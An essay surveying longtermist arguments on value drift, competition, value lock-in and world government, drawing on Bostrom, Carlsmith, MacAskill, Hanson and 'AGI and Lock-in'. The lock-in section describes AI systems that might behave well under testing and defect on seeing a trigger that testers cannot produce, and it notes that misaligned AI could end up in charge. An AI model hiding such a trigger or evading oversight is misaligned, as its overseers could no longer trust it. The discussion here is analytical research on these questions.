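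In one scenario, minds save effort by handing their mental tasks to specialised modules, which become standardised so that they can work together. The economy grows, but eventually it may contain no complete minds, and perhaps no consciousness. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose everything that does not make them more productive. Play, humour, friendship and art are part of human life at least partly because they once helped people survive or attract partners, but under new conditions endless dull work might be more advantageous. Bostrom calls those who still care about such things as play and art eudaemonic agents, after a Greek word for flourishing. His argument does not require anyone to attack them, because selection will displace them if they reproduce a little more slowly than others.

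Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed what selection rewards. For example, a singleton could tax tireless workers to support people who spend part of their time living well, so that competition would continue but no longer favor the tireless workers.

Scott Alexander's *Meditations On Moloch* (2014) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on advanced technology. Once one competitor finds that it can gain by sacrificing something everyone values, the others must make the same sacrifice or be outcompeted by those who do. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes any money. If every farm runs a filter costing $300 a month, the pollution stops and each earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off.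 He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others have the same incentive to switch theirs off, and if they all do, every farm is back to earning nothing.

Alexander names several things that have kept such contests from consuming everything. People sometimes have resources to spare. Some sacrifices are physically impossible, since a slave who gets no food cannot work. Firms often compete by giving customers what they want, and people can coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken most of these limits, and he ultimately wants a single power that shares human values to control the whole process. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly argue that biological people need some minimum of well-being to keep competing, which limits how bad competition can make their lives, but that digital people might have no such minimum.

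*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, finds this too pessimistic and suggests that much of the trouble would disappear if people were 95% selfish instead of entirely selfish. The fish farms allow a rough test. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms a total of $999. If he counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents of his own, the harm to them matters to him only as much as losing about $50, so he still switches it off. He would have to count each dollar as about thirty cents to leave the filter on. If ten thousand farms each lost a dollar, five cents would be enough. So slight kindness helps most when many people bear the cost, and even then the owners who feel none will earn more. The fishers of Alanya did not depend on kindness, because they could see who was fishing in the wrong spot.

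### Compete first, spend later

Alexander and Bostrom both assume that caring about something other than winning makes a competitor weaker. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, disputed this in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading*. He argued that people who want a happy world need resources to create one, so they have as much reason as anyone to work, save and defend themselves now. They can do whatever the most ruthless competitor does until they are safe, and only then spend what they have gained on happiness, so their values would put them at very little disadvantage.

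How much a culture loses by diverting growth to things it values for their own sake depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two cultures start at the same size and grow continuously, one at 2% a year and the other at 1.98% because it diverts a hundredth of its growth in this way. After 200 years, the slower culture is about 96% of the size of the faster one, and after 1,000 years about 82%. After 10,000 years, it is e^(−0.0002 × 10,000) = e^(−2), or about 13.5%, of the size of the faster one.

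Growth at 2% cannot continue for anything like 10,000 years. It would multiply the economy by about 7 × 10^86, which is millions of times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even 1,000 years of it would multiply the economy by nearly 500 million. If growth ends within a few centuries, the more generous side will end up with nearly everything it would have had if it had been less generous. Selection by small differences in growth is therefore less of a threat than the selection rule alone suggests.

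But competition may continue after growth ends. Once there is nothing new to acquire, a society can still gain by taking from its neighbours, and one that has begun to spend its resources on happiness is a tempting target. Shulman's strategy therefore works best with the strong defensive advantage that Assadi describes, and it requires people to know when they have become safe.

Human cultures face a further difficulty because the people who save resources are not the people who are meant to use them. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on the intention to stop competing one day, that intention has about a 2% chance of surviving all 400. At 99.9%, the chance is 67%. The children of people who worked and fought for a distant goal may come to admire work and fighting for their own sake, in which case the culture will have lost its original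 values even if it is still competing successfully.

### When goodness loses

In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two dangers that he thinks Alexander treats as one in his essay. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative, as with the fish farms or an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this danger because all the parties want a way out and better technology may help them agree on one.

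Carlsmith worries more about contests in which good values are themselves a handicap. Shulman's argument relies on what the researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is a competitor he compares to a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. Suppose that burning up most of a galaxy gets a colonist to the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, and could agree with other such people that nobody should do it. The locust loses nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy, so the others have nothing to offer it in return for stopping.

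Most of his other conditions are closer to ordinary history. Good people may refuse to lie or steal when their opponents will not. The most effective strategy may involve exploitation or tyranny, so using it would already be a defeat. Good people may also have vulnerable people to protect, or ideas that are harder to spread. They may lose time by stopping to ask whether they are doing wrong. A society that doesn't care what its descendants value also saves the effort of teaching them.

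None of this means that good values lose to every rival. The assumption is false if even one value system has an advantage, and Carlsmith admits that he gets to pick which one. Whether competition would produce locusts is a separate question. He thinks competition pushes in that direction, because those who come to value power for its own sake may be better at getting it. The historical record is mixed, since both conquest and the kind of cooperation in Turchin's model have often worked. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that too short a time to settle what wins in the long run.

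Even a world of locusts might contain something of value. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with such intelligence, they would be conscious. They might also have to keep inventing and adapting, which would at least make their world varied. Carlsmith considers these possibilities too uncertain to rely on. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against values like the locusts', but he finds that restraint frightening too. He compares it to Cronus swallowing his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

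## The argument for locking in a good outcome early

If drift can spoil good values and competition can defeat them, people living in a good world have a reason to stop both while they still can. Few writers defend this conclusion in full, though many accept parts of the argument for it:

1. The world is good now, or soon will be.
2. If nobody controls how values change, the changes are more likely to make the world worse than better.
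3. A single authority could prevent those changes.
4. Under such an authority, the good state would last for a very long time.

Therefore, people should create the authority soon and have it preserve the values they now hold.

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because a good world that will probably get worse may still have some chance of becoming far better. Lock-in removes that chance along with the risk of decline.

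### Who accepts the premises

Whether a world is good enough to preserve depends on how demanding one's morality is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live very happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Someone who thinks only abundance and freedom matter would keep this world. Moorhouse and MacAskill would not, and they judge the present much more harshly because they think the misery of tens of billions of farm animals each year may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. They add that conservatives, environmentalists, socialists and most religious people also believe today's world has gone badly wrong, though for incompatible reasons.

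Hanson's theory of drift seems to support the second premise, but he mainly fears that societies will become less able to sustain themselves, not that they will become morally worse. Bostrom and Carlsmith come closer to the premise when they worry that competition will eliminate what people value. Hanson's view is far from theirs. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his views, several people treat the world of his book *The Age of Em*, in which copied minds running on computers do nearly all the work, as a dystopia to avoid. Someone who appears to be Hanson replies that this world contains a great deal he values, probably more than ours does. People who agree on how values will change can therefore still disagree about whether the change is for the worse.

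MacAskill thinks that future technology could let an authority hold its values fixed, while Hanson doubts that even immortal rulers would keep the same values. Hanson also points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power ruling the Earth would probably have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, which may limit how long the good state could last. Few people would mind that limit. But an authority that preserved good values for that long would also preserve its mistakes, so the fourth premise makes the choice more important without favouring either side.

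Part of the urgency comes from fear that the chance will pass. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a published conversation between two friends, one argues that humanity should not settle other planets until it has a good world government, because the speed of light would divide people living around distant stars into competing factions that no government could manage. The same friend then notices that only a world government could enforce such a ban. People might also face the decision before anyone has prepared for it. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note from the research organisation where MacAskill works, considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a world government in practice.

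Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why leaving values open can seem "morally reckless". Someone living in a decent society would hardly want to risk a fascist takeover a few centuries later. But a fascist would not want to risk a later turn to liberal democracy either. Anyone confident in their values can put them into the first premise and reach the same conclusion, so the argument alone does not protect against locking in terrible values.

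### When waiting is better

A simple model shows how much the decision depends on each premise. It is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figures.

Suppose the best attainable state of the world is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and locking in today's values secures a state worth v. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value, if v is 0.6, locking in is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best attainable state and a 40% chance of extinction.

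If the world stays open instead, each century brings a chance a of reaching the best state for good and a chance b of falling to zero for good. Otherwise the world remains open and faces the same chances in the next century. It must end up in one state or the other eventually, so its chance of reaching the best one is a/(a + b). Waiting is better when

a/(a + b) > v, or equivalently a > b × v/(1 − v)

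If v is 0.6, a must be more than 1.5 times b. If v is 0.9, a must be more than nine times b, and if v is 0.1, more than a ninth of b. For a given v, only the ratio of a to b matters. If a is 3% and b is 2%, the world stays open for 20 centuries on average and has a 60% chance of ending well. If both chances are a tenth as large, it stays open for 200 centuries on average and still has a 60% chance of ending well.

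The second premise means that b is larger than a. If so, waiting has less than an even chance of success, and locking in is the better choice whenever v is at least 0.5. If v is below 0.5, waiting can still be better even if change will probably ruin the world.

**Impatience.** The model so far treats a good state that begins in 5,000 years as no worse than one that begins now. Suppose instead that a person divides the value of anything a century away by 1 + r, and that a century in the open world is worth u on the same scale as v. Waiting is then worth

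(a + r × u)/(a + b + r)

Impatience favours lock-in only if the open world is worse than the locked-in one while people wait, perhaps because they must live with arms races. If the two are equally good in the meantime, so that u equals v, r drops out of the comparison and the original condition returns. If the open world is worse, even a small difference matters a lot. If a is 3%, b is 1% and v is 0.6, a patient person should wait, since waiting is worth 0.75. But if u is only 0.5, lock-in becomes better once r exceeds 6% a century, or about 0.06% a year. At 1% a year, which is modest by economists' standards, waiting is worth only about 0.51.

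The world may recover from some falls. If it returns to its earlier state after half of them, and v is still 0.6, a needs to exceed only 0.75 times b. The threshold is the same if every fall is permanent but leaves the world in a state worth 0.3 instead of zero. Hanson's forecast of a collapse followed by a new civilisation counts as a recovery only if the new civilisation can still reach the best state.

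Falls can also be worse than the model allows. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a scale starting at zero ignores futures that are worse than nothing. If a fall leads to a state worth −1, a must exceed four times b. But a failed attempt at lock-in can also end below zero, and v has to include that possibility. For example, an attempt with an 80% chance of a state worth 0.9 and a 20% chance of a tyranny worth −0.6 has a v of 0.6.

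**Uncertainty about v.** Suppose that v is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, because people do not know whether their values contain a serious mistake. If they must decide today, only the average of 0.6 counts. If they could find out first, the answer changes. Take a at 3% and b at 2%, so that locking in now and staying open indefinitely are both worth 0.6. A society that waits one century, learns the true value of v, and then locks in only if it is 0.9 can expect

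0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.74

The extra 0.14 is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. People get it only if they really learn something during the century, can still lock in at the end, and judge by standards that have not drifted. A society that has slowly stopped caring about cruelty might conclude that its ancestors' concern for victims was a mistake, and describe this as learning the true value of v.

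### Are the values right?

The main objection to early lock-in is that people do not know whether their values should last. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and brutal punishment. These wrongs came from moral beliefs more than from poverty, and often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong. An authority that locked in the best moral opinion of almost any past century would have locked in some of these wrongs.

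This history also counts against the second premise. If past values were worse than ours, then uncontrolled change has improved values on the whole. A defender of lock-in can reply that this impression of progress is unreliable, because even if values had changed at random, each generation would find recent views closer to its own than older ones. But someone who makes this reply can no longer treat their own values as the product of moral progress, which is one of the better reasons to preserve them.

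Moorhouse and MacAskill think future mistakes could be at least as serious as past ones and harder to notice. For example, philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or also in goods such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement has little practical effect today, because health, money and education usually improve well-being on all of these views. But a civilisation that can design new minds could fill the world with blissful beings who know nothing and have no friends, which would be wonderful if well-being consists in pleasant experience but a nearly total waste on another theory.

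Digital minds would bring a similar difficulty. If people own them like other software, the result could be oppression on a vast scale. If they receive full voting rights, they may soon outnumber and outvote humans, which would be a catastrophe on views that give special importance to human values. No cautious compromise is safe on every moral view, and an authority that locked in today's values would settle these questions when it had hardly begun to consider them.

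Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people might alter their own preferences, or their children's, until they were content with a mediocre world. Their satisfaction would then not be evidence that v was high.

### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest calculating a future's value by multiplying separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, instead of adding them, to show how one mistake could spoil an otherwise excellent future. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. A world that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59, close to the 0.6 used above. If it scores 0.9 on four and, without anyone noticing, 0.1 on the fifth, it is worth less than 0.07.

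This applies only to the extent that the important factors multiply. A happy society with little cultural variety still seems to have most of what makes a society good, so some factors may add rather than multiply.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more general argument, which considers the main ways of valuing a future in turn. If value increases in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This would remain roughly true even if the total value of the universe had an upper limit. The universe is probably so large that humanity could change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value would still rise almost in proportion to resources.

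One could instead set a low limit on the value that humanity itself can add. But if good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could lose more than half its value because a tiny fraction of its resources went towards suffering. If good and bad things are combined before the limit applies, many futures do count as nearly ideal. Oddly, though, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bad things, adding a single star system of happy people would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one.

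Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views make the best futures a narrow target. They admit that this is hard to accept, because it means people should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse the bet is treating v as higher than 0.6, which is an understandable reason to be more willing to lock in. A low v also does not mean that a world is bleak. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world could be radically better than ours and still be a tiny fraction as good as the best one.

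When people are unsure which moral view is right, their conclusions can depend on how they combine the views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to three views. On one, value has no limit, so common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 of the best future. On the other two, value has a limit, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53. But this way of averaging assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, the discovery should have made people give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary choices, which is absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible. These give the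 unlimited view more influence and so lower the value of common-sense utopia, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

A narrow target lowers a as well as v, because values that change without guidance will rarely hit it. Suppose v is only 0.1, b is 2% and a is 0.1%. Waiting then has less than a 5% chance of success, and locking in a very imperfect world is about twice as good. MacAskill's own estimates could be used to argue for this. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible futures would. On those figures, a guaranteed state worth 0.2 would be more than twice as good as the future he expects, if anyone could guarantee one.

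His answer is that people can aim for a good outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to building aircraft: very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them. Moral design is harder to check, because a bad moral theory may not fail as visibly as a bad aeroplane. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that some people will find out what is good and trade with the rest to get much of it than that everyone will come to agree. Threats and extortion could destroy what such bargains achieve, however. If they are right that aiming can work, the sensible course is to avoid both lock-in and unguided change until people know what to aim for.

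### A temporary hold

The long reflection is the best-known proposal for doing this. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests that it might last tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to spread to the stars. Toby Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill once said it might take a million years. In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to fulfil its potential.

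In the model, reflection should raise a, because people would deliberately search for better values, and lower b, because they would forbid anything that could ruin the world in the meantime. Values would remain open to change. MacAskill wants them to change through reason, empathy and persuasion, and he denies that a high birth rate or fast growth shows that a society is morally better.

But while values remain open to change, one ideology could end the reflection by winning a war or silencing its critics. This leads MacAskill to the lock-in paradox, in which a society must lock in some institutions to keep its values from being locked in. He would limit how populous any one country may become and protect cultural and political variety, as well as certain forms of free speech so that better ideas can spread.

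The paradox is less troubling than it sounds, because constitutions routinely make a few rules hard to change so that people can safely disagree about the rest. But the fixed rules are not morally neutral. A religious community that regards blasphemy as a grave wrong would lose something important if free speech became permanent, and a people with large families would see a population limit as directed at them. MacAskill's proposal differs from locking in values outright because it leaves most other questions open, so the difference shrinks as the list of fixed rules grows.

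Even a successful hold might not teach people much. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and do not realise how bad they are, so they need a long process of repair that may fail. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting material progress could damage people's ability to reason and improve morally. A society that forbids most new ways of living would have to judge them without seeing them tried.

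### Hanson's criticism

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues against a long pause on irreversible change. Even without a decision as dramatic as settling the galaxy, many people's small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this should be called world government.

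He then argues that people living under such a regime would grow used to a static world of moral discussion, and that many would come to regard it as ideal. If ending the hold required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the attempt, and the reflection might go on forever.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter replies that a hold could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The answer, again apparently from Hanson, is that almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible if people are willing to do whatever it takes to reverse it, so such a hold would forbid hardly anything. But if the difficulty of reversing a change matters, the hold must cover a large part of ordinary life. Another commenter doubts that any society would fund research into Alzheimer's disease and other effects of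 ageing while forbidding people to live past 120 until philosophers had approved of it thousands of years later.

Defenders of reflection also argue that a static world would be easier to maintain than Hanson supposes, because people lived with very little change for most of history and many still dislike it. If so, his other worry becomes more serious, since people who are comfortable with a pause on change have little reason to end it.

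In his 2022 review, Hanson applies the same fear of central power to the lock-in paradox, since whoever enforces MacAskill's fixed rules could go on to fix values too, a risk MacAskill does not consider. Hanson accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but he guesses that a central power would make them converge much faster. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he expects less benefit in return for the danger, although he grants that more deliberation probably would not hurt.

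The model can include this danger as a chance k, each century, that whoever enforces the hold makes it permanent. Suppose that reflection gives an a of 1% and a b of only 0.2%, and that a captured world is worth 0.2. Without any capture, the hold would be worth 0.83, far better than locking in 0.6 today. With capture it is worth

(a + 0.2 × k)/(a + b + k)

and this falls below 0.6 once k exceeds 0.7% a century. At that rate, a hold of 1,000 years has about a 7% chance of capture and one of 10,000 years about a 50% chance. Few governments have gone even 1,000 years without somebody seizing control of them, so 0.7% looks optimistic for any institution of a familiar kind. These invented numbers do not refute the long reflection, but they are a strong reason to doubt the versions that last for many thousands of years.

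MacAskill does not seem to have answered Hanson by name, but his later work takes the danger more seriously than his book did. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might be secure for only ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. A worldwide agreement on a few minimal norms could also grow gradually into a thorough lock-in without anyone planning it. This is very close to Hanson's complaint, and it applies directly to the few fixed rules in the lock-in paradox.

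MacAskill's remedy is to use the same process for good ends. He would start with something small, such as a one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, rather than ask the world to commit to centuries of reflection. The people in charge could extend the pause if they needed more time. Or the leading country could call a worldwide convention and give it a month to write a constitution, and the delegates might adopt a temporary one that expired after a year. Each decision would draw on what people had learned since the last.

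This deals with Hanson's point about vetoes, because the hold now ends unless people agree to continue it. It deals less well with the risk that the people in charge of renewal will keep renewing it. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 under a law that makes emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and every president since has renewed it. A commenter, Jacob Watts, points out that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, also describes a world sliding gradually into lock-in. People living under these constitutions might not be able to tell for a long time whether the process was working as intended or leading to lock-in.

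By early 2026, MacAskill had made the long reflection one option among several. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, he argues for "viatopia", an intermediate society on course for a nearly best future without having decided what that future is. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. He says past utopias look dreadful to later generations, and ours would probably look no better. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes keeping a wide range of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and avoiding war.

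The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This requirement again raises the lock-in paradox and Hanson's worry about whoever has the power to defend the arrangements.

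## How a world government could hold values fixed, and how it could fail

An authority created to preserve a good state of the world can do so only while it lasts. Suppose its founders want an even chance that it will last a million years, roughly the shortest period that counts as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so if the risk of collapse, p, is the same in every century, it must satisfy

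(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.5

which makes p about 0.007%.

No state has come close to this. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) put the generation time of nations at about 250 years in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*. If that is their average lifespan and the risk of collapse is constant, about 33% of them collapse each century, nearly 5,000 times the limit. The risk from natural disasters alone might exceed the limit. Toby Ord estimates a 0.01% chance this century that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes will destroy humanity or permanently ruin civilisation. At that rate, the chance of avoiding both for a million years is 37%.

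*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that past governments are a poor guide because advanced AI could remove the things that brought them down.

### What has ended past regimes

They name four overlapping causes. Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also undermine a regime just by living better than its subjects do.

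Leaders die, and their successors may want something else. In democracies, new generations of voters gradually replace old ones. New technology and ideas change which values spread. Farming, for example, crowded people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Subjects also rebel, sometimes with the help of the soldiers and officials the regime depends on.

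Removing only one of these causes would not make a government last much longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else would soon remove him. If all four causes were equally common and independent, removing one would make the average regime last only a third longer. For a government to have even odds of lasting a million years, each cause would need to have less than a 0.002% chance per century of bringing it down.

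### Storing values and carrying them out

A world government faces no threat from foreign powers. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on artificial general intelligence to address the other causes, and defines it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

To hold values fixed, a world government would first have to remember them exactly. Writing does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. A government with AGI could store whole minds and question them. These might be emulations of human brains, or artificial minds that had talked with the founders at length about their wishes.

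Digital copies can be extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and every year the government compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. With three copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about 0.03%. With thirteen, the chance of this happening at any point in a million years is about 0.002%. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a fire could destroy all the copies in one building. A government could reduce this risk by keeping copies all over the world, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

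The second job is to carry out the values. Rulers today must rely on people who also want money, status and safety. AI systems that wanted only what the government was founded to achieve would never stage a coup, and they would not age. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that people could learn, given enough time and money, because lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, its values would only have to be similar to the founders', and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant government could ban better AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that if people build powerful AI without solving the problem, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge.

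### Keeping the values from drifting

Even with perfect storage, a mind can change as it learns. Suppose the founders told the government to preserve democracy, and software minds later appear that can copy themselves a million times before an election. The government must decide whether each copy gets a vote. After centuries of dealing with such questions, its concept of democracy may differ from the founders'.

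Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting the original mind whenever a hard case comes up. The government could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them argue. Systems doing everyday work would regularly return to an earlier, well-tested state, and other systems would supervise any that needed long experience.

Regularly resetting copies of a mind to their original state partly answers Hanson's doubt that immortal rulers would keep their values. People change their minds because of age, social pressure, new information and new arguments, and only the first would disappear if nobody grew old. A ruler who lives for 10,000 years has all that time to change, while a copy that is reset after a day's work has only that day. But repeatedly resetting minds that can suffer might be a terrible wrong, as *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, and a good government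 might refuse to do it.

A majority vote among copies removes random drift, but it does not help if the same argument persuades them all. A government that feared this could avoid the argument, stop doing philosophy, or, in the extreme case, halt technological and social change. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way. This is the most reliable way to preserve values, but it is also the least likely to reveal that they are wrong, so it is a poor choice for founders who are unsure of their values.

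Testing might also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw a signal its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The system could recognise the signal by multiplying the factors together. The government would therefore need to supervise the system whenever it met something new, or be able to read its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a willing government could probably develop AI that was transparent enough, though they are far from certain.

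### Staying in control

A government with overwhelming power must also keep it. In principle, it could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems or, less drastically, have a loyal AI watch every person all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the same surveillance would cost about $3 trillion a year after three decades.

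Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a government would need to go so far. It would have to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if exposure to them could change its AI systems. They are least sure about computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a very centralised world.

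*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a forum discussion started by an evolutionary psychologist, raises a different objection, that as long as people reproduce, natural selection will favour those who find ways around their rulers. The psychologist argues that an AI with fixed values will be unable to keep up, while one that adapts will not keep its values. But an AI could change its methods while keeping its goals, which is the purpose of restarting the original mind. A commenter also points out that animals' bodies have been suppressing rebellious cells for hundreds of millions of years. Animals still get cancer, but their lineages survive because offspring replace those that die.

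Aliens are harder to rule out as a threat. Hanson expects any power ruling the Earth to meet them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that they could end an otherwise stable regime. An encounter that far off would not affect a lock-in of a few million years. But a government that had halted technological progress to protect its values would struggle to defend itself against aliens, and could not leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

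This argument is about what is feasible, and it assumes that the holders of most of the world's economic and military power have agreed to create the government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about storing information and resisting disruption, and less confident about building loyal AI and preventing drift. They think a society could more likely than not stay stable for trillions of years if it met no aliens, but they admit that they cannot identify every source of drift. If an unidentified source changed the government's values once every million years on average, the government would probably not keep them for even one million years.

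### Successors and neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states had been short-lived by nature or only by luck. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. So to last, a regime must control who succeeds its leaders. But a regime with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn from those neighbours or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system.

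A world government would not face this dilemma, since its future leaders would have no neighbours to learn from. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. AGI could increase both dangers.

Sandberg's four-year figure measures how long dictators rule, while Caplan is concerned with what their successors do, so the figure doesn't contradict him. North Korea is a better test of his argument. Power there passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011 without a great change of system. The country keeps most of its people from seeing the outside world and has fallen very far behind South Korea, which fits Caplan's dilemma. A world government could isolate its people just as thoroughly without falling behind anyone.

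Some regimes also handle succession well. *Political science meets physical science* reports research by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on autocracies born in revolution, which last unusually long because revolution unites their leaders and destroys rival elites. The article also lists long-established democracies as stable. Democracies are stable partly because they let policies and leaders change, so they are a better model for making a world government last than for fixing its values.

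Herb Kahler, one of Caplan's readers, replied on Econlib that having no neighbours would also protect people, because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to justify taking extraordinary powers. This is a fair point, but despots can use domestic enemies as the justification instead. Stalin's purges relied heavily on accusations against Soviet citizens, though many of the charges involved foreign plots.

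### Would it decay?

Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* why some systems improve with time while others get worse. Software is his clearest example of decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, so each change makes the next one harder. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but people nearly always end up throwing large systems away and writing new ones.

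Laws also accumulate and become entangled. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result. Empires rise and fall. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, although the research Hanson cites finds that they are no more likely to die. This finding counts against his argument if rot means growing fragility.

Error correction would not prevent this kind of rot, because every individual change may be correct. A government made largely of software might be especially prone to it. It could protect itself by changing very little, but only if the world around it also stayed much the same.

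*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. The paper used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Its main database, MOROS, contains 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800. According to an article on Resilience, a second database with 291 polities gave similar results.

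Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains that a person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Some states last for millennia because their risk of collapse stops rising with age.

The levelling off is easier to explain away than the rise. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones end first and the survivors look safer as a group, even if each of them is becoming more fragile. This effect cannot produce a rise, but gaps in the record might. A state that lasted only ten years may have left no trace, which would make young states look safer than they were.

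The study is also weaker evidence about values than about states. Kemp, in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, dates the end of a state by significant changes in its form, function or sovereignty. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, says the researchers added profiles mainly of Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The fall of a dynasty can therefore count as the end of a state even though Confucianism survived it. Values can also change while a state lasts. Britain has had the same state for three centuries, but its people have changed their minds about slavery, religion and the position of women.

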